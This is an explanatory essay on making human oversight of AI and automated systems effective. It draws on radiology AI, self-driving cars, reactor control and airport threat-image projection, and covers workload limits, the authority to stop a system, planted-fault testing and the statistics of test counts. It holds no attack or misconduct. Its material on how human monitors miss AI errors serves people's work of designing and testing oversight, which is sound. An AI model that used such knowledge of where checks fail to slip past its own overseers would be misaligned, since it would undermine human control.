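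Even a good average safety record does not justify leaving a known defect in place. A company can usually fix how its cars behave around school buses, or keep them away from the buses until it does, without withdrawing the whole fleet. Regulators rarely have to choose between a proven fleet and none at all, which is when the argument about delay is most persuasive.

### Where removing the operator has worked

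Operators have been easiest to remove where designers could restrict the conditions a system works in. Metro trains run on protected track. Waymo began in a few cities, on streets it had mapped in detail. Scotland's eye-screening software examines one kind of photograph for one disease. Such restrictions make unfamiliar situations less likely, but somebody has to keep them up to date. In May 2026, according to *Data*, a news report from Arizona, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

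Removing the operator is also safer when the system can safely stop or pass the case to someone else. A metro train can usually brake and wait, and eye-screening software can refer an unclear photograph to a specialist. A car can't always stop safely and an airliner in flight can't stop at all, which is a good reason to be slower to remove pilots.

Finally, showing that a system is safe without an operator requires enough exposure to reveal rare failures. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human rate of one per 45 million miles. Waymo has driven about twice that distance, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Some fatal crashes may also have little to do with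 the car's driving. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away.

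## What makes a human operator an effective safeguard?

A human operator is an effective safeguard if they catch most of the machine's dangerous errors in time and seldom block its correct actions. Employers and designers influence how well operators do this through what they show them, how much work they assign, whether they let them stop the machine and how often they have them practise. Experiments support some of these measures, while the evidence for others is mainly their long use in aviation and nuclear power. None of them guarantees that an operator will miss few errors, so the employer also has to test the operator.

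### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A hospital can reduce it by having the radiologist read the scan and record a provisional finding before seeing the software's flags. In *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, the Substack author behavioralengineer recommends the same order for reviewing software changes, and notes that a checklist or a collapsed panel on the screen is enough to try it.

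Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

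Operators who judge more independently of an AI can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose an AI tool misreads 50 of 1,000 scans. Suppose also that when radiologists record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, the share of its errors they correct rises from 40% to 60%, but the share of its correct readings they override rises from 1% to 3%. Uncorrected AI errors then fall from 30 to 20, while wrong overrides rise from about 10 to 29. The change is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error does at least about twice as much harm as a wrong override.

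The new order also leaves a record of what the radiologist and the AI each concluded separately. Once the hospital knows the true diagnoses, it can use this record to check whether review lowers the error rate and whether the radiologist's unaided reading is getting worse. Drivers and most control-room operators can't work this way because the machine acts before they could record a judgment of their own.

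### Showing evidence and uncertainty

Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer can monitor a system successfully only if they have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, a reactor display that plots the cooling valve's position beside the temperature would show a growing fault while the controller is still compensating for it.

Explanations of an AI's answers don't always help people notice when the answers are wrong. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one case the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in experiments with mazes that explanations reduced overreliance if they made the AI's answer easier to check.

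That suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps the reviewer find out faster when the AI is wrong. A circle around a suspected bleed helps, because the radiologist can look at the spot. A paragraph of fluent reasoning may take longer to check than the scan itself. Neither helps with a bleed the tool missed, so the radiologist still has to search the rest of the image.

A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate. About nine in ten of the flags that a CT tool marks as 90% certain should be real bleeds, and a hospital can check this against its own records. Even accurate scores may not be enough. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not by themselves make their decisions more accurate.

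### Limiting the workload

Reviewers need enough time for each case and regular breaks from watching. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss airport security research centre, cites a study in which screeners became worse at detecting threats in baggage after ten minutes when workload was high. Many airports limit the problem by rotating staff between positions, often about every 20 minutes.

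An employer can use the time a proper check takes to calculate how many cases an operator can handle in a day. If a careful reading takes four minutes and a radiologist reads for six hours a day, the limit is 90 scans. A hospital that assigns 300 scans a day leaves 72 seconds for each. In a workshop reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses.

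In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) proposes hard caps on daily caseloads, a ban on approving cases in batches, and compulsory rotation between tasks. Naito argues that AI output can grow without limit while human capacity can't, so review eventually becomes a formality. The paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. Its argument fits AI agents better than medical scans, because the number of patients limits the number of scans.

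Adding a second reviewer does not always help. behavioralengineer cites an experiment by Cymek (2018) in which pairs who received no individual feedback detected fewer automation failures than people working alone, apparently because each relied on the other. An employer who wants two checks should have the reviewers work separately and should score each one individually.

### Authority to stop the system

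Faas and colleagues summarise four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024 for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when intervention is needed, control over their own conduct (which fatigue can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. An operator with a stop button can still lack the motivation to press it if managers punish false alarms.

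Suppose an unnecessary reactor shutdown costs £50,000 and an accident costs £20 million. Shutting down is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.25%. An operator who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will probably wait for much stronger evidence, and by then it may be too late to prevent the accident.

The Piper Alpha disaster shows that an operator with formal authority to stop work may not use it promptly. When the North Sea oil platform caught fire in July 1988, killing 167 people, two connected platforms kept producing for some time, which maintained the pressure in the pipelines feeding the fire. The manager of one of them, Claymore, could have shut down production himself but delayed, partly to consult the company's staff on shore.

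A company can reduce such delays with a written rule that the operator may stop the system without asking and will face no penalty for an honest false alarm. It should also hold drills in which operators actually stop the system, and change targets that conflict with the rule. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

### Manual practice and simulator checks

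Regular practice is part of the job in aviation and nuclear power. Airline pilots typically return to the simulator every six months, and American reactor operators must pass an operating test every year. These checks would be a sensible model for operators of AI systems, although researchers have tested few practice schedules for such operators.

Practice should include surprises. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots in a simulator, half with varied and unpredictable faults and half with predictable ones. The first group coped better with a new problem afterwards. A chemical plant could likewise put operators in charge of a simulated reactor without warning, when a fault is already developing and one instrument is giving a false reading.

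Operators can practice visual inspection outside live work. Schwaninger and Wales reported in *One year later* that baggage screeners improved with training software that gets harder as they get better. A hospital could give radiologists archived scans to read without AI, so that they practice the skill without denying any patient the tool's help.

### Giving people the cases they judge better

A person may judge some cases better and an AI system others, so an employer can divide the work between them. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 200 of which show the effects of earlier surgery.

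| Who reads the scans | Errors on 800 ordinary scans | Errors on 200 after surgery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 8 (1%) | 24 (12%) | 32 |
| Radiologist | 24 (3%) | 12 (6%) | 36 |
| AI for ordinary scans, radiologist for the rest | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar division using past mammograms. Their AI classified the cases where its confidence was high and referred the rest to a radiologist. The AI alone was less accurate than the radiologists, but the combination found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than radiologists reading every case. The researchers had a commercial interest in the software, and a study of past images can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult cases.

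Dividing the work leaves some of the AI's decisions without a human check, so the hospital should have someone review a random sample of those decisions. It should also keep measuring both error rates, because an update could change which cases the AI handles well.

Some reviewers may also be better than others at overruling the machine. behavioralengineer describes a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) of American bail decisions. In that study, most of the judges' overrides were worse than the algorithm's recommendations, but a smaller group of judges improved on them. An employer could use test results to decide who may override the system, though someone must still be able to stop it in an emergency.

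### Testing with planted faults

Airports have long measured whether screeners notice rare dangers. Their threat image projection systems insert a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals that the item was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener clears the bag, the system records a miss. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to work on radar operators and factory inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

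Planted threats also give screeners feedback and make threats less rare, which should help them notice real ones. Under EU rules, a screener whose score falls too low needs extra training. At many airports, the screener must also pass an image test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher scores tended to do better on the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in score, a screener's odds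 of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher.

A hospital could adapt the method by inserting archived scans with known bleeds and removing the AI's marks. It should include errors the AI has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot, and the software must keep the test results out of patients' records. For reactor operators, a simulator is safer than planting false readings on a working reactor's display, because the operator might respond by changing the real process.

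The test also needs cases where the AI is right, to measure how often people wrongly override it. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate from their airport data, because screeners also rejected bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

### How many tests are enough

An operator who misses 10% of faults has a 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, chance of catching 29 planted faults in a row. A run of 29 catches therefore supports a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. A run of 28 is slightly too short, since the chance is 5.2%. If the operator misses one fault, the same conclusion requires 46 tests in total. Showing a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence requires 299 catches in a row.

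Many good operators would fail this test. Someone who misses only 5% of faults has just a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. After a failure, the employer therefore needs more evidence to tell whether the operator's miss rate is above 10%.

If an operator misses 6 faults in 60 tests, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 20%. In the earlier reactor example, the automatic trip has to be twice as reliable if the operator misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, so a cautious engineer would design for 20% until more tests narrow the range.

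Testing a whole team gives a more precise average. If 20 operators together miss 30 of 300 faults, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate is about 7% to 14%, assuming the tests are independent. But that average could include one operator who misses half. In the airport study, Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to be tested on about 100 planted images before the scores could roughly separate stronger from weaker performers. For decisions that affect a person's job, they recommend a stricter standard, which required 214 images on average.

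### Why recognisable tests overstate performance

Operators who recognise a planted fault as a test may catch it without having the skill to catch a real one. Suppose they recognise a third of planted faults as artificial and catch all of these, but catch only 70% of the others. Overall, they catch 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.7), or 80%, of the planted faults. The measured miss rate is 20%, although they miss 30% of realistic faults.

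Airport screeners notice artificial images. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. However, screeners may find fewer flaws when they are working through a queue of bags than when they have time to look for them.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that threats were easier to detect when they lined up poorly with the other items in the bag. They estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

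In the study by Buser and colleagues, screeners found 79% of the real items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Visible flaws in the planted images probably explain only part of the gap. Some planted items were also easy, and screeners may have come to recognize images that the airport reused. An employer should therefore replace the test cases regularly, vary when they appear and run some covert tests as a check.

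### When another safeguard is better

If engineers can specify both the danger and a safe response, an automatic stop is better than an operator. The operator's job is then to find out why the stop activated and authorise the restart.

Restricting what the AI may do without approval can let the operator review occasional requests instead of monitoring constantly. Suppose a reactor controller makes 1,000 adjustments a day, and only five exceed 5% of the normal feed rate. If only those five need the operator's approval, the operator can spend ten minutes on each, or 50 minutes a day. This works only if the small adjustments can't add up to a dangerous change, so the restriction should also cover the total change over time.

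No simple limit can identify a missed bleed on a scan, so a second AI may be the better check. It should come from a different developer and use different training data, and the hospital should test whether it catches the first system's errors. If the two systems disagree on 500 of 10,000 scans, radiologists who read only those 500 can spend 20 times as long on each as if they read all 10,000. Both systems may still miss the same bleed, so radiologists should also read a random sample of the scans on which the systems agree.

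Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents. Such systems may need built-in limits before deployment. People would set those limits, investigate breaches and decide whether to expand what the agents are allowed to do.

### Green's burden of proof

Green proposes a two-stage process in which institutions should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. The proposal concerns government algorithms used in consequential decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, but the reasoning also applies to safety-critical work.

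First, the agency writes a report that justifies using the algorithm. Some uses would be unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency considers how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgment. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgment, the algorithm should mostly decide alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgment, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if experiments show that it helps them.

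If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must test the two together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, then testing the professionals who will do the work. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, including when they override it.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the plan. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

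The most obvious objection to testing human oversight is cost. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that the studies need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after an update or a change of staff. Small companies would find such testing especially difficult.

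A basic experiment need not be very expensive. If 20 radiologists each read 60 scans at three minutes per scan, the reading takes 60 hours in total. Collecting scans with confirmed diagnoses would probably cost more, but a manufacturer could do that once for many hospitals. Each hospital could then run a smaller test with its own staff and workload.

Operators' responses to rare disasters are harder to measure, because no company can wait for enough disasters to happen. Simulators partly solve this problem, and the US nuclear regulator accepted evidence from simulators when it approved NuScale's smaller crews.

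Delay can also lead to deaths if the AI would improve on current practice even with imperfect oversight. A hospital could prevent some of these deaths by introducing the tool in a trial while keeping its existing checks, instead of banning it until every study is complete.

### Frameworks from 2025 and 2026

Recent frameworks differ in how much proof of effective oversight they require. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with experiments, and suggest using an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but neither fact shows that staff catch errors. A company with poor oversight might therefore pass the checklist easily, so a regulator would also need other reasons to order an experiment, such as the severity of the possible harm.

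*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods for verifying them. For human oversight, the methods include checking whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and whether the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who oversees what, what information they receive, how they decide and what they can do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

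They also distinguish three levels of effectiveness. An operator might only take over when the AI fails, might detect and correct its errors, or might work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. A company should state which level it claims, because each needs different evidence. A successful takeover drill, for example, doesn't show that the operator can detect a subtle error.

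| Proposal | What it asks for | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Justification before adoption, then public review | Experiments beforehand and monitoring afterwards |
| Langer and colleagues | A workable mix of checklists and experiments | Experiments when checklists are inconclusive |
| Gaube and colleagues | Documented roles, information and interventions | Less likely and less severe harm, by a method still to be developed |
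| Faas and colleagues | Screens and tasks that keep overseers informed and motivated | Design ideas from workshops, without measured catch rates |
| Naito | Limits on caseload and batch approval | A theoretical argument |

Green's proposal is the most demanding because it makes permission depend on test results. The later frameworks are more useful for deciding what to build and record before the test. A company could use Gaube and colleagues' template to design the operator's job, then plant faults to test whether the design works.

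### Evidence to request

A regulator or underwriter could replace the question "Is there a human in the loop?" with requests for specific records.

| Evidence to request | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Number of planted faults, misses and wrong overrides | The company gives only a percentage, or only the catches |
| How the company keeps tests realistic, with any covert-test results | Staff know when tests will happen or have seen the cases before |
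| Error rates for the AI alone, the person alone and both together | Nobody has compared them |
| Time available in an emergency and response times in drills | The company reports an average and omits the slowest responses |
| Cases per shift, time per case and length of each watch | The log shows hundreds of approvals a few seconds apart |
| Stops and overrides in the past year, and what followed | Managers penalised people for honest false alarms |
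| Dates and results of manual practice and surprise drills | Current operators have never run the process by hand |
| Sensors, displays and models on which both operator and AI depend | The operator sees only what the AI reports |
| Dates of the tests and of later changes to the AI, screens or staffing | The tests describe an arrangement that no longer exists |

If an operator goes a year without stopping the machine, the operator might be inattentive, or the machine might have made no dangerous errors. Planting faults can help to tell which. A small clinic may have too few cases to measure its own miss rate precisely, but it can still provide its logs and the manufacturer's test results.

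If a company has no evidence of how often its operator catches errors, an analyst can calculate the risk as if there were no operator. In the reactor example, the automatic trip would then have to be ten times as reliable as it would need to be with an operator who misses 10% of errors. The company could build the more reliable trip or test its operators to show that the extra reliability isn't needed.
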